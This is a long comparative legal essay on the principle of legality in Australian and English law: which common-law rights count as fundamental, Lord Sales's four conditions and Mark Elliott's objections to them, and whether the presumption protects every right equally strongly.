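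The simplest reason is that Parliament may change rights it has created. In *Elliott v Minister* (2018), a commercial fisherman challenged a new system of quota shares. The New South Wales Court of Appeal thought that if the presumption applied to his right to fish at all, its effect would be "muted", since a right that a statute confers is "inherently liable to alteration by statute". But a sovereign Parliament can also alter any common-law right by statute. The presumption is meant to require clear words for such changes, and the court's reason does not explain why taking away a worker's compensation should need less clarity than taking away a landowner's right to keep people out.

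It seems to me a mistake to treat all these conflicts alike, and Chen's own objections help to divide them. He is persuasive that a limit written into the same Act is part of the right Parliament granted. He is also right that the ordinary rule about repeal can handle most clashes between two Acts. A minister's regulations are different, because Parliament made the right and somebody else is reshaping it.

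Under English law, ministers cannot use a general power in one Act to defeat rights granted by another, whether or not those rights are on a list of fundamental rights. In a 1996 case that the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants brought, ministers had used a general power to withdraw benefits from many asylum seekers. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that the regulations were unlawful, because they would leave people too destitute to pursue the asylum claims that another Act allowed them to make. Lord Reed relied on the same rule in *UNISON*, as a further reason why the fees could not defeat statutory employment rights. O's lawyers also relied on it, but Lord Hodge answered that the 2014 Act had specifically authorised the higher fees, so the case was decided on the Act's clear words.

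English judges also give some whole statutes special protection. In the Metric Martyrs case, Lord Justice Laws proposed that general words in a later Act cannot repeal a "constitutional" statute, meaning one that shapes the relationship between citizen and state in some overarching way, or that enlarges or diminishes fundamental constitutional rights. Lord Neuberger, a former President of the UK Supreme Court, has suggested that this may be only an extension of the principle of legality. Laws's examples included the Reform Acts, which extended the franchise from 1832 onwards, so on his view Parliament needs clear words to repeal the Acts that gave people the vote. This is logically compatible with Lord Hodge's view that the vote itself is not a common-law right because those Acts created it.

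### Refusals in Australia

Outright refusals seem to be rarer in Australia. The clearest is *Australian Crime Commission v Stoddart* (2011). The Commission summoned Mrs Stoddart for questioning about her husband's business, and she claimed a privilege against giving evidence that might incriminate him. A lower court had accepted that the common law recognised such a privilege and that the Commission's Act had not removed it. The High Court held by five to one that the privilege had never existed. Her lawyers cited old cases about whether a wife could be a witness against her husband in a criminal trial, which the majority thought was a separate question. Justice Heydon dissented, partly because lawyers had long believed that the privilege existed.

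In *Stoddart*, as in *Elgizouli*, the judges relied on a lack of precedent, but they focused on what old cases had decided and gave little attention to whether the privilege was desirable. Their argument was narrower than the one Lord Kerr and his colleagues had about the death penalty.

More often, Australian judges assume that a right may count and find the statute clear enough to override it, as in a 2005 case about citizenship. Amos Ame was born in Papua when it was an Australian territory, and he was an Australian citizen until Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975. Regulations then ended Australian citizenship for people who became citizens of the new country, and the High Court held that the regulations were effective. Chen places the decision among those in which judges neither accept nor reject the idea that the presumption protects statutory rights, because the words would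 have displaced the presumption anyway. Other courts have openly doubted the idea, as the Western Australian Court of Appeal did in 2015 about the right to claim unfair dismissal. The High Court has not settled the point.

Judges can also define a right narrowly instead of refusing to treat it as fundamental. During the Covid pandemic, New South Wales restricted the movement and work of unvaccinated people. In *Kassam v Hazzard* (2021), the state's Supreme Court did not doubt that bodily integrity was fundamental, but held that the orders did not infringe it because nobody was being vaccinated against their will. The orders did restrict freedom of movement, but that was the purpose of the public health legislation.

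Australians have had less reason to ask whether the principle of legality protects the vote, because their Constitution requires that the people choose the members of Parliament. In *Roach v Electoral Commissioner* (2007), Vickie Roach, a prisoner in Victoria, challenged a federal Act that took the vote from everybody serving a sentence. The High Court struck the Act down but left in place an earlier rule that applied only to sentences of three years or more, so Roach, who was serving six years, still could not vote.

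## How do Australian and English judges decide what belongs?

Judges who refused to treat a right as fundamental usually named something it lacked, such as a precedent or a source outside statute, but seldom said what would have been enough. Their judgments and lectures contain at least four tests: how long the common law has recognised the right, how much the rule of law depends on it, whether Parliament accepts it, and whether international human rights law supports it. Judges often combine two or three of these without saying which is decisive.

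### Four tests

A right's age looks like the most objective test of whether it is fundamental. *Al-Hawsawi v Security Service* (2025) came before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the UK's intelligence services. The claimants accepted that the services may receive information that another state has obtained by torture, but argued that the services must not encourage torture, for example by sending questions for a prisoner when they know, or ought to know, that his captors are torturing him. The government's lawyers denied that any such principle existed and relied on *Elgizouli*, the case about evidence for an American trial that could end in an execution. The Tribunal distinguished *Elgizouli* because the common law had allowed the death penalty, whereas torture had been unlawful for centuries.

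In his lecture *Substantive Principles of Administrative Law*, Singh (2026) counts freedom from torture, personal liberty and freedom of expression among the rights that the common law treats as fundamental. He is a Court of Appeal judge and presided over the Tribunal when it decided *Al-Hawsawi*. He ended the lecture with two cases that show the weakness of relying on the past. In 1926 the courts upheld a council's policy of dismissing women teachers when they married, and in 1996 they upheld the dismissal of gay people from the armed forces. Singh found it hard to believe that judges would decide either case the same way today. Neither case was decided on the principle of legality, but a judge who asked only what the common law had long protected would have found little to help the teachers.

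Importance to the rule of law is a better reason for protecting a right than age, but it covers fewer rights. Lord Reed's argument in *UNISON* applies to access to the courts but not to rights over land. Lord Cooke offered a wider version in *Daly* (2001), a case about prison officers examining prisoners' legal letters while the prisoners were out of their cells. He said that some rights are "inherent and fundamental to democratic civilised society", and that conventions and bills of rights recognise them rather than create them. That formula could cover land, bodily integrity and much else. But people who disagree about whether a right is fundamental will probably also disagree about what a civilised democracy needs.

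International human rights law at least supplies a text. In *Mabo*, Justice Brennan called it "a legitimate and important influence on the development of the common law", especially where it declares universal rights, and the recognition of native title rests partly on that reasoning. Meagher has asked whether international norms should also guide Australian judges in deciding what the principle of legality protects. He worries that treaty rights bring a proportionality test with them. There are two further difficulties. The seven treaties on the Australian Parliament's checklist include rights to health and to an adequate standard of living, which a judge can do little to protect by reading general words narrowly. The government ratifies treaties, so if every treaty right triggered the presumption, ministers could add to the protected rights without an Act.

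### French and Sales

The tests of age and importance both assume that a judge can tell a fundamental right from an ordinary one. Justice McHugh doubted this in *Malika Holdings v Stretton* (2001), the customs case in which he remarked that the presumption was becoming a fiction. He warned judges to take care before declaring a principle fundamental, because statutes so often infringe rights and depart from the general law. Justice O'Connor had thought such laws improbable in 1908, but they had become an ordinary part of a parliament's work. McHugh still accepted that some principles are fundamental and that a statute needs clear words to displace them.

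Two judges have since drawn opposite conclusions from much the same observation. One of them, Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, agrees in *The Principle of Legality and Legislative Intention* (French, 2018) that a presumption about what legislators intend is "at odds with contemporary legislative agendas". He would therefore give up the presumption about intention and keep the protection. He argues that when a statute allows more than one reading, the judge chooses between them, and a reference to Parliament's intention only declares afterwards that the choice was legitimate. He concludes that the principle of legality "properly stands alone".

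On this view, a right matters whether or not members of Parliament care about it, though Parliament can still remove it in clear words. Public Law for Everyone reports that French sees the principle as "judicial damage control", needed because statutes increasingly infringe rights. That explains why judges may protect a right that legislators dislike, but not which rights qualify. French's own list came mostly from Corrin's country report.

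Lord Sales instead kept legislative intent as the basis of the principle of legality and narrowed the list of rights it protects. He wrote that a court must ask whether a right had "such a level of acceptance among parliamentarians" that it formed part of the context in which they meant to act. Acceptance by others with important constitutional roles, such as senior civil servants, could be evidence of this. A right that politicians had never accepted would fail the test, however good the judges' reasons for valuing it.

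Requiring "acceptance" sets a stricter test than Sales had set earlier. In the passage that Meagher quotes, Sales objected to courts protecting rights of which Parliament was not squarely "on notice". A drafter can be on notice of a right that nobody in government likes. Tax officials, for example, may think legal professional privilege a nuisance and still know that a general power to demand documents will not override it.

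### Four conditions

Sales set out his test more fully in a talk to judges at the Royal Courts of Justice in November 2025. The talk was a reply to Mark Elliott, who writes Public Law for Everyone and had criticised the judgment in *Spitalfields*, the case about councillors' votes. Sales (2025), in *Anxious Scrutiny and the Principle of Legality*, says that four related conditions should be met before the principle applies:

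1. A constitutional right or principle is present and closely connected with the statutory provision.
2. The right or principle is so clear that Parliament itself can be taken to recognise it, which makes it plausible that Parliament legislated on the unspoken assumption that it would modify the statute.
3. Courts can identify the right or principle by reasonably objective criteria.
4. The change to the ordinary meaning of the text is plausible, and the court can state it in a way that respects Parliament's choice of words.

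Even then, he adds, sufficiently clear words will override the right.

The restaurant owner's claim under the imaginary Food Safety Act would meet all four conditions. A power to demand answers directly affects the privilege against self-incrimination. Parliament has expressly removed the privilege in so many Acts that it plainly knows the privilege applies when an Act is silent. A long line of cases recognises the privilege. The exception is also easy to state. The owner must answer unless the answer could incriminate him.

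Sales gives three reasons for being strict. Courts must respect the language Parliament chose, and they have no authority to legislate. They also work in public, so they must be able to show that they applied objective criteria when they departed from the ordinary meaning of an Act. He thinks the departure is considerable, because the court gives the words "what is in substance an amended meaning".

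An interest that fails the test may still lead a court to apply heightened scrutiny to an official's decision. Sales thinks judges can justify this more easily than applying the principle of legality, because they are only restraining an official with a discretion. When they apply the principle, they restrain Parliament, at least to the extent of insisting on clear words. He also argues that the presumption must have a fixed strength, which Elliott disputes.

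### Is Parliament's intention counted twice?

In a December 2025 reply on Public Law for Everyone, Elliott objects that Sales uses Parliament's intention twice. On the usual account, a judge asks first whether the right is fundamental and then whether Parliament intended to override it. Under Sales's second condition, the judge must also ask at the first step whether Parliament accepts the right. Elliott calls this double counting, and thinks it turns a question of constitutional principle into an empirical one about legislators' opinions.

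The objection is a little less damaging than it sounds, because Sales could answer that he is asking about two different intentions. One is a standing assumption that Parliament brings to all its work, and the other is what Parliament meant to do in a particular Act. People distinguish the two in ordinary life. A woman who lends her car to a friend assumes that he will not race it, and whether she set that assumption aside this time depends on what she told him.

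Elliott asks how a judge would find out whether parliamentarians accept a right, and this question is harder to answer. Legislation is the obvious place to look, but in *Moohan* and *Spitalfields*, both about voting, the UK Supreme Court counted legislation against a common-law right. If an Act that protects a right shows that the right is only statutory, judges have to look for Parliament's acceptance elsewhere, possibly in committee reports or the government's drafting guidance. Speeches are harder to use because the Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning what members say in Parliament. Elliott points out that a court searching for such evidence might well seem to be making something up, which is what Sales wants to avoid.

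Elliott also doubts that judicial review itself would pass the test. Parliament regularly enacts clauses that try to exclude it, so legislators may not accept it as fundamental. But this example may help Sales. Parliament would have no reason to write such clauses unless it assumed that judicial review was available without them, just as it would not need to remove the privilege against self-incrimination if the privilege did not apply by default. Repeated express exclusions are fairly good evidence that Parliament knows the rule, but whether they show that it accepts the rule depends on how strictly acceptance is defined.

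Elliott's most serious example is a Parliament with a populist majority whose government has announced that it wants to free officials from the courts. Parliament passes an Act that appears to exclude judicial review. On the orthodox view, a judge asks whether the words are clear enough. On Sales's view, Elliott argues, the judge might never reach that question, because nobody could plausibly say that this Parliament accepted judicial review as fundamental. The presumption would then disappear when people most needed it. The difference matters if the government states its aim boldly in speeches but drafts the bill vaguely, which is close to the situation that worried Lord Hoffmann.

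In his May 2026 post on *Ismailov*, the sanctions case, Elliott went further and argued that the second condition could leave the principle of legality with almost no effect. He reasoned that the principle matters only when a statute's natural meaning conflicts with a right, and that this meaning would itself suggest that Parliament did not accept the right. This probably overstates the problem. Drafters often use broad words like "any person" and "any question" without thinking about the exception, so the words are weak evidence that anybody in Parliament rejected the privilege.

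Sales's own account also contains some tension. If Parliament legislated on the unspoken assumption that its words were subject to a right, a judge who reads them that way is following Parliament, not amending its text. Elliott makes the related point that a provision has no settled legal meaning until a court has interpreted it in light of the existing law. Sales can reply that a judge may mistakenly attribute to Parliament an assumption it never made. That risk is a good reason to ask for evidence that Parliament had notice of the right, but a weaker reason to ask whether Parliament approved of it.

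Sales's test also has difficulty with rights that were not yet accepted when the statute was passed. Parliament passed the Prison Act in 1952, when probably not many members accepted that prisoners should have private correspondence with their solicitors, let alone interviews with journalists. *Leech* and *Simms* look right under the test only if a court describes the rights more generally, as access to justice and free speech. Native title fails the test however generally a court describes it, yet courts protect it against statutes passed when Australian law denied that it existed.

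Sales sometimes puts the test less empirically. Speaking in March 2025, he said that the principle of legality comes from values that common-law judges have endorsed and from their conception of how Parliament legislates (Sales, 2025). That is closer to an assumption that judges make about a respectable legislature than to a finding about its members' views. The phrase "taken to be recognised" in his second condition could mean either. If it refers to an assumption, much of Elliott's case against the condition fails, but the condition also imposes much less discipline than Sales wanted.

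### The orthodox account

Singh gave his lecture in March 2026, between Elliott's two replies. He describes the principle in the usual terms and does not ask whether Parliament accepts each right, though he finds "right" an awkward word for some of the interests the principle protects.

He also mentions a case that shows how the choice between his account and Sales's can affect the reading of a statute. In *Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago v Maharaj* (2023), Singh gave the judgment of the Privy Council on a 1920 Sedition Act. In 1940 the Privy Council had refused to read a requirement of incitement to violence into similar legislation in the Gold Coast, now Ghana. In *Maharaj* the judges thought that, because of the principle of legality and quite apart from the country's constitution, there was much to be said for reading the Trinidadian Act as requiring an intention to incite violence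 or disorder. It would be hard to reach that reading by asking what a colonial legislature in 1920 accepted about free speech.

Singh takes objectivity seriously. He quotes the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote that a judge is not "a knight-errant roaming at will", and he says courts should be guided by, among other things, objectivity, certainty, legitimacy and respect for the other branches of the state. Sales would agree with all of these. But Singh looks for them in the law's own principles, which change. He says that "the evolving values of society" shape a concept like reasonableness, though he leaves open how a judge should identify those values.

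### What the Convention added in England

The English list grew quickly in the 1990s, before the Human Rights Act. The UK had accepted the European Convention in the 1950s, and from 1966 individuals could take complaints to the court in Strasbourg, but British judges could not enforce the Convention directly. In *Brind* (1991), journalists challenged a ban on broadcasting the voices of people who spoke for certain organisations in Northern Ireland. The House of Lords rejected their argument that the Home Secretary had to use his general power consistently with the Convention. But Lord Bridge still called freedom of expression a right, without taking it from the Convention, and said that only "an important competing public interest" could justify restricting it.

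In *Derbyshire*, where a council tried to sue a newspaper for defamation, the Court of Appeal relied on the guarantee of free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The House of Lords reached the same result on the common law alone, and Lord Keith was pleased to find that the common law was consistent with the Convention. In *Simms*, Lord Hoffmann thought that much of the Convention already reflected the common law. If that was true, it is odd that English judges said so little about a common-law right to free expression until they had the Convention's language to draw on.

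Comparison with Australia gives some evidence that the Convention influenced English judges. In 1998, in the shoplifting article case, French J said that the common law did not support free expression strongly enough to make it a right. By then, English judges had been calling it a right for several years. The two countries share most of their older case law, but only England was answerable to the Strasbourg court. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Australian judges reached a similar position about ten years later without a convention, although they had the English cases to draw on.

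The UK's losses at the European Court of Human Rights also put pressure on English judges. In *Smith*, the Court of Appeal accepted that an official needs a stronger justification the more his decision interferes with human rights, but upheld the ban on gay people serving in the armed forces. In 1999 the European Court held that the ban breached the right to private life. It added that the English courts had set the threshold of irrationality so high that they could not properly consider whether the interference was justified. A judge who wanted such cases resolved in England had a reason to find that the common law already protected the right.

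After 2000 the Convention changed what people could sue for. Briggs's *Protecting Human Rights* (2025) uses privacy as its main example. In *Kaye v Robertson* (1991), journalists got into the hospital room of an actor recovering from brain surgery, then photographed and interviewed him although he was in no state to consent. The Court of Appeal could not stop publication, because English law had no general action for invasion of privacy. It could only forbid the newspaper to imply that he had agreed. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004), the House of Lords developed the old action for breach of confidence into what judges now call misuse of private information. A claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the court then weighs the claimant's privacy against the defendant's freedom of expression.

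### If Britain leaves the Convention

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court judge, gave that lecture in November 2025, when withdrawal from the Convention had become a live political question. Both of the UK's main right-wing parties now advocate leaving the Convention and repealing the Human Rights Act. The Prosperity Institute, the think tank that published *Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights*, has drafted a bill that would authorise the Prime Minister to give notice of withdrawal and repeal the Act. Baxter (2025), in *Common Law Post-ECHR*, reads the lecture as an understated outline of the constitution that might follow withdrawal.

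Briggs thinks people should not be unduly fearful of repealing the Human Rights Act. In his view, the common law has absorbed much of the European Convention on Human Rights over 25 years, and repeal would not undo that without much more specific legislation. His best evidence is privacy, where judges wrote the Convention's tests into a common law action. He accepts that people would lose the Act's stronger rule of interpretation and its declarations of incompatibility. The principle of legality would remain, but he calls its protection weaker.

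Public Law for Everyone's *Misplaced optimism* (2025) replies that even if the common law came to recognise every Convention right, repeal would still make a difference because the stronger tools would be gone. Elliott is also less confident about the rights themselves, given the Supreme Court's recent caution. Singh's lecture lends that doubt some support, since he says the common law has not always treated privacy and freedom of assembly as fundamental, and that English law came to recognise them more directly through the Human Rights Act.

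Repeal would also test the second of Sales's conditions. A lawyer can now say that Parliament clearly recognises the right of assembly, because it enacted that right in 1998. If Parliament repealed the Act, a minister's lawyer could say that it had withdrawn its recognition. Opposing counsel would reply that Parliament had rejected a treaty and a court in Strasbourg, not the freedom to meet in a park, and the outcome might depend heavily on what ministers had said about the repeal. Under French's approach, repeal would matter much less, because the right's weight never came from Parliament.

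### How far the split is national

Most of the disagreement is within each country, though the two 2019 articles make it look like one between Australia and England, since French was Chief Justice of the High Court of Australia and Sales is now Deputy President of the UK Supreme Court.

Sales's *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2019) names critics of the idea of legislative intention in both England and Australia. The English critics include Andrew Burrows, who thought the concept unhelpful, and Sir John Laws, who wanted to replace it with the purpose that judges can find in the statute itself. The Australian critics include Kenneth Hayne, formerly of the High Court. Elliott and Singh, who are English, do not treat legislators' acceptance of a right as a test for whether it belongs on the list of fundamental rights. Chen, an Australian, writes that the principle of legality is concerned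 with actual legislative intention, which is closer to Sales's view than to French's.

Australian scholars have argued about this for longer and in more detail. AUSPUBLAW's *The Principle of Legality as a Reflection of the Constitutional Relationship* (2018) argues that courts impute to Parliament the intention not to remove rights, and describes the principle as a "soft constraint" on legislative power. Crawford discusses a democratic justification, under which the principle ensures that Parliament pays proper attention before it removes a right. In *The normativity of the principle of legality*, Brendan Lim argues that the choice of justification settles which rights count. On one view, legislatures do not intend to remove *fundamental* rights, so a court must find out which rights legislators regard as fundamental, a test close to the one Sales later proposed. On the other view, courts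 attribute this intention to Parliament as a way of improving the political process. A right's prestige should then matter less than the risk that nobody in Parliament will notice its loss, which would favour prisoners and foreigners over landowners, who usually have somebody to speak for them.

The courts differ more than the scholars do. In *Lacey*, the sentencing appeal, six judges of the High Court of Australia, including French, said that a collective state of mind in the legislature is a fiction that serves no useful purpose. English law also treats Parliament's intention as something that courts attribute to it, as Lord Nicholls explained in 2001, but the UK Supreme Court has been stricter about which rights qualify, as in *R (O)* and *Spitalfields*. The High Court of Australia has not adopted a test of parliamentary acceptance, but its judges are not necessarily generous. Meagher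 titled his 2021 article on their use of the principle "On the Wane".

English judges can also be strict with less harm, because the Human Rights Act usually protects a right that they don't recognise as fundamental. This will be true only while the Act remains in force.

### Control over one's personal data

No court in either country has clearly decided whether people have a fundamental common-law right to control information about themselves, so this possible right is a good example on which to try the tests. It would cover more than secrets. A person's address or shopping is hardly secret, but she may still want a say in who keeps a record of it, what they do with it and whom they give it to.

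Suppose a Public Services Act lets a minister make regulations "for the sharing of information between public bodies". He uses it to combine everybody's tax, medical, school and benefit records in one database that every department can search. Suppose the Act also overrides any existing data protection law that might stop him. Would the principle of legality require clearer words?

If age is the test, a narrower right has a stronger claim than the broad one. The common law has never given people general control over facts about themselves, and *Wainwright* shows how cautious judges have been even about privacy. But judges have long been wary of officials who obtain information for one purpose and use it for another. In *Marcel* (1991), a dispute over documents that police had seized, Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson imagined the police, the tax authorities, the health service and other agencies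 gathering everything they held about a person in one file. He called this "the badge of the totalitarian state". In 2016 the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a senior tax official who had spoken off the record to journalists about a film investor's tax affairs. The statute allowed disclosure for the purposes of the department's functions, and the judges read that narrowly, because a wide reading would have undermined the old duty to keep taxpayers' information confidential. The minister's database closely resembles the file that worried Browne-Wilkinson.

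The rule-of-law test gives only indirect support to a general right to control personal data. Courts and elections can work without such a right, though they work less well if officials can look up the medical history of anyone who sues or criticises them. Letters to lawyers already have their own protection. A judge using this test would probably keep some records out of the database and allow the rest.

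There is plenty of evidence that Parliament accepts a right to control personal data. The UK Parliament passed data protection Acts in 1984, 1998 and 2018, and Australia has had a federal Privacy Act since 1988. Senior civil servants, whose acceptance Sales treats as evidence, deal with these laws every week. But if judges follow *Spitalfields*, they may say that the right exists only because of those Acts. The statutes that show acceptance would then count against the right. This is a practical example of Elliott's objection about evidence, and Sales could probably avoid it only by finding the right in older cases about confidential information.

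International law gives more support. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, and its supervising committee said in 1988 that states must regulate by law the holding of personal information on computers. The Strasbourg court treats the state's storage of personal records as a matter of private life. An Australian judge who followed Justice Bell's suggestion and treated every Covenant right as fundamental would readily accept this one. Other judges might answer as Lord Hodge did in *Moohan* about unincorporated treaties.

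Sales's fourth condition is perhaps the hardest for the broad right to meet. Nobody thinks control over personal data should be absolute, since a hospital must be able to tell another hospital about a patient's allergies. Data protection law therefore uses standards such as fairness and necessity. A court that read the Public Services Act as allowing only fair or necessary sharing would be adding a test of justification to the text, and Sales says such a reading is seldom plausible. The narrower right meets the condition more easily because a judge can state it as a rule: officials who compel someone to give them information for one purpose may not use it for another unless an Act clearly allows it.

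A judge in either country would therefore be more likely to protect the narrower right, and would probably call it confidentiality. That protection would stop the minister from pooling tax returns, which people have to file. It would do much less to protect records that a department bought from a supermarket.

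## Is every right on the list protected equally strongly?

Judges could more easily recognise a right to control one's personal data if they could give it weaker protection than some other rights. They could require somewhat clearer statutory words before a minister pooled everybody's records, but not words as clear as a power to detain people requires. Whether they can do this depends on whether the principle of legality sets one fixed standard for how clear a statute must be before it overrides a right.

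The words "any question" are not enough to make the restaurant owner answer under a strong presumption, but they might be under a weak one, especially as inspectors would catch more sellers of spoiled meat if sellers had to answer. If the presumption is always strong, a judge who puts a councillor's vote on the list must protect it as firmly as freedom from detention, which is a good reason to keep the list short. If the strength varies, she can add lesser interests to the list and protect them less.

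### One strength and a strict threshold

In his talk on *Spitalfields*, the case about councillors' votes, Sales argued for a single "preordained strength". His argument starts from the way Parliament writes statutes, most of which lay down bright-line rules that either apply or do not. When Parliament wants a judgement of degree, it uses a word like "reasonable". Sales thinks judges are looking for an assumption that Parliament left unspoken, so it has to be one Parliament could plausibly have made. Parliament may well have assumed that a power to run prisons did not let governors block letters to a court. He thinks it is much less likely to have assumed that "you may do this" meant "you may do this only if it is justified".

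Protecting every qualifying right equally strongly would also help judges show that they are not inventing limits. If the strength of protection depended on how highly a judge valued the right, a minister who lost could fairly ask where that valuation came from. Sales therefore wants one demanding standard for rights that meet his four conditions. He thinks heightened scrutiny also needs a threshold, although it varies by degree.

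### The case for grades

In his reply on Public Law for Everyone, Elliott accepts that judges must draw a line between fundamental rights and others. But he argues that fundamental rights differ in weight, and that courts already demand clearer words to remove the weightier ones. He quotes Varuhas, who sees "a hierarchy of rights" in the cases and says that judges sometimes require express words, rejecting even a necessary implication, because so much is at stake. In *Raymond v Honey*, Lord Bridge required express words to remove the right of access to the courts.

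Sales cites the same article by Varuhas for its warning against reading tests of justification into statutes. Varuhas can describe what judges do and also object to some of it. According to Meagher (2023), in *Fundamental Rights and Necessary Implication*, Varuhas thinks the UK Supreme Court is in effect reviewing the merits of ministers' rules without its usual restraint when it applies the principle of legality to them.

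Elliott also denies that the limits judges read into statutes are usually bright lines. In *Leech* and *Daly*, prison staff could still examine legal letters so far as was necessary or proportionate. Both cases concerned a loosely worded power to make prison rules, which was itself far from a bright line. This is a good answer to Sales's point about how Parliament writes, but it does not show that the presumption varies in strength. A court could always require the same clarity before letting a statute remove a right, and still allow proportionate interference with that right.

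Sales's own account of judicial review causes him more difficulty. He says Parliament understands the ordinary rule that officials must act rationally, legislates in light of it and implicitly endorses it. That rule is an unspoken condition on nearly every statutory discretion, and it is a matter of degree. If Parliament can assume one such condition, it is hard to see why it could not assume another.

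### The Prince's letters

Elliott's main example of a very strong presumption is a case about letters from the Prince of Wales, now King Charles. Rob Evans, a *Guardian* journalist (not the Sydney protester in the other *Evans* case), asked seven government departments for their correspondence with the Prince between September 2004 and April 2005. They refused, and in 2009 the Information Commissioner, who oversees the Freedom of Information Act 2000, agreed with them. Evans appealed to the Upper Tribunal, a judicial body with the same status as the High Court. In September 2012 it ordered the departments to release the letters in which the Prince advocated a cause.

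The departments did not seek permission to appeal. Four weeks later the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, used section 53 of the Act to block disclosure. That section lets him do so by certifying that he has "on reasonable grounds" formed the opinion that the departments complied with the Act. The Divisional Court upheld his certificate, but the Court of Appeal set it aside. In the UK Supreme Court's *Regina (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015), five of the seven judges held that the certificate was unlawful, though they did not agree on why.

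Lord Neuberger, with Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, relied on two principles. The first is that a court's decision binds the parties and, unless a higher court or a statute overrules it, nobody may set it aside, least of all a minister. The second is that courts review ministers' decisions. On the Attorney General's reading of section 53, a minister would be reviewing a court's decision. Lord Neuberger said that Parliament would have to make such a power "crystal clear", and had not done so in section 53. He held that a minister does not have "reasonable" grounds if he simply disagrees with a tribunal that considered the same material. A minister could still use the veto if, for example, circumstances had changed materially since the decision.

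Lord Neuberger's reading of section 53 requires more clarity than *Coco* did. The Act in *Coco* was silent on entry, whereas the purpose of section 53 was to let a minister override a decision about disclosure. *Coco* also lets a court imply a power that a provision needs to operate, but according to Elliott, Lord Neuberger's reading left an express power with very little effect.

Lord Wilson and Lord Hughes dissented. Lord Wilson thought that judges who read the section this way were rewriting it and overlooking the sovereignty of Parliament. Lord Hughes said that giving effect to Parliament's intention is itself part of the rule of law.

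Lord Mance and Lady Hale agreed with Lord Neuberger about the result but not about what the section meant. Public Law for Everyone's *Of Black Spiders and Constitutional Bedrock* (2015) contrasts their approach, which examined the Attorney General's reasons, with Lord Neuberger's, which began from constitutional principle. They accepted that a minister could veto disclosure because he disagreed with the tribunal, but he needed more than a rational opinion. Rejecting the tribunal's findings of fact or law required the clearest possible justification, and weighing the competing public interests differently required solid, properly explained reasons. The Attorney General had relied on findings radically different from the tribunal's without adequately explaining why.

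Only three of the seven judges adopted the reading on which Elliott relies. The other four, including both dissenters, thought the words did let a minister disagree with the tribunal about the public interest. *Evans* is good evidence that some senior judges demand exceptionally clear words before a minister may overrule a court, but weak authority that the law requires them. Sales could call the three judges' approach a mistake, as the dissenters in effect did, but it is not easy to dismiss as an oddity, because Lord Reed, who agreed with Lord Neuberger, also wrote the judgment in *UNISON*.

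According to Policy Exchange's *Judging the Public Interest* (2015), a think-tank paper critical of the judgment, the Cabinet Office released the letters six days after the general election that May. The paper proposed an Act to restore the veto. Parliament had already dealt with royal letters more simply. The New Law Journal (2015) notes that a 2010 amendment exempted all communications with the heir to the throne from disclosure, so a request like Evans's would now fail.

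### A death on the wharf

Australian judges have said more about the rights that receive weaker protection. In 1990 a forklift reversed over and killed Barry Gifford, a wharf worker in New South Wales. His three children did not see the accident but heard about it later that day. They sued his employer, saying that the news had caused them psychiatric injury. A 1944 Act let the parents and spouse of a person killed by negligence sue for such injury, but let other relatives sue only if the death happened within their sight or hearing. The employer argued that the Act had abolished any other claim that relatives might have at common law.

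The High Court of Australia rejected this argument in *Gifford v Strang Patrick Stevedoring Pty Ltd* (2003). Justice McHugh repeated his warning from *Malika* and said that the presumption is strong for a fundamental right but weak for a right "to take or not take a particular course of action". He thought the presumption "borders on fiction" for these ordinary rights and should count, if at all, only when everything else is evenly balanced.

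McHugh classed the right to sue for psychiatric injury as ordinary, unlike the right to a fair trial or to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The children still won the point, because the 1944 Act provided that liability "shall extend to include" certain claims, and its history showed that Parliament meant to help bereaved families. The High Court had earlier rejected a claim by a mother whose son had drowned in a council's trench. The Court sent the children's claims back for trial on the remaining issues, including whether they had suffered a psychiatric injury.

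*Gifford* shows that not every claim-right is fundamental, since the right to sue for negligence is as much a claim-right as the right to sue for trespass. But it does not settle the argument between Sales and Elliott. As Cardell-Oliver (2017) points out in *Parliament, the Judiciary and Fundamental Rights*, the distinction between fundamental and ordinary rights determines whether the principle of legality applies, not whether some fundamental rights get more protection than others. Sales could therefore accept nearly everything McHugh said.

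### Does a more important right get more protection?

Cardell-Oliver compared the leading Australian cases and concluded that the strength of the presumption varies, but largely because judges use different methods without acknowledging it. They differ, for example, in how they treat a statute's purpose. Under *Coco*, officials must show that preserving the right would defeat that purpose entirely. Officials met this test in *De Vonk* (1995), which concerned a power to question people about their income. Failing to declare income was an offence, so anyone with undeclared income could have used the privilege against self-incrimination to refuse every question about it.

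In *Yuill* (1991), the High Court let a company inspector demand documents covered by legal professional privilege because withholding them would "hamper" his investigation. The Court disapproved of this looser test in *Daniels*, but Chief Justice French cited *Yuill* again in the first *Lee* case.

Judges also disagree about whether broad words with a plain meaning are enough to override a right. The majority in *X7* held that general words did not authorise questioning an accused person, but the majority in *Al-Kateb* accepted general words as authority for indefinite detention. Justice Kiefel has taken both approaches. She insisted on specific words in *X7* and *Lee*, but two months after *Lee*, in a challenge to *Al-Kateb*, she and Justice Keane wrote that the lack of any qualification in the Migration Act was "eloquent" of an intention to detain.

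If Elliott is correct, the importance of the right should explain much of this variation. Cardell-Oliver tested that explanation and three others that judges have offered: the size of the intrusion, a history of similar laws, and whether a court supervises the power. Importance explained little of the variation. In *Al-Kateb*, Chief Justice Gleeson called liberty the most basic human right, but he was dissenting, and the majority let general words override it. The size of the intrusion doesn't explain that result either, since detention with no foreseeable end is about as large as an intrusion can be.

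Arguments from history have had more success in limiting protection. Courts have long held that bankrupts must answer incriminating questions even if the statute does not mention the privilege against self-incrimination, because Parliaments have required such answers for centuries. But the majority in *Lee* denied that these cases form a special category. Only French relied on court supervision in that case.

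Some Australian writers and judges nevertheless favour a variable presumption. Crawford (2022), in *An Institutional Justification for the Principle of Legality*, argues that courts should treat existing common-law rights as weights on a scale and, other things being equal, prefer the reading that leaves the common law intact. The weight would depend on the part of the law at stake. Crawford finds support in the judgments of Justices Gageler and Edelman in *Probuild* (2018), a case about a building-payments Act. But he concedes that a variable presumption is "a challenging one" and that judges have struggled to rank parts of the common law.

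The presumption may also be getting weaker for every right. Meagher thinks recent High Court decisions no longer insist on the strict *Coco* test for necessary implication. A change in that general standard would not show that judges protect some rights more strongly than others.

### What a drafter can predict

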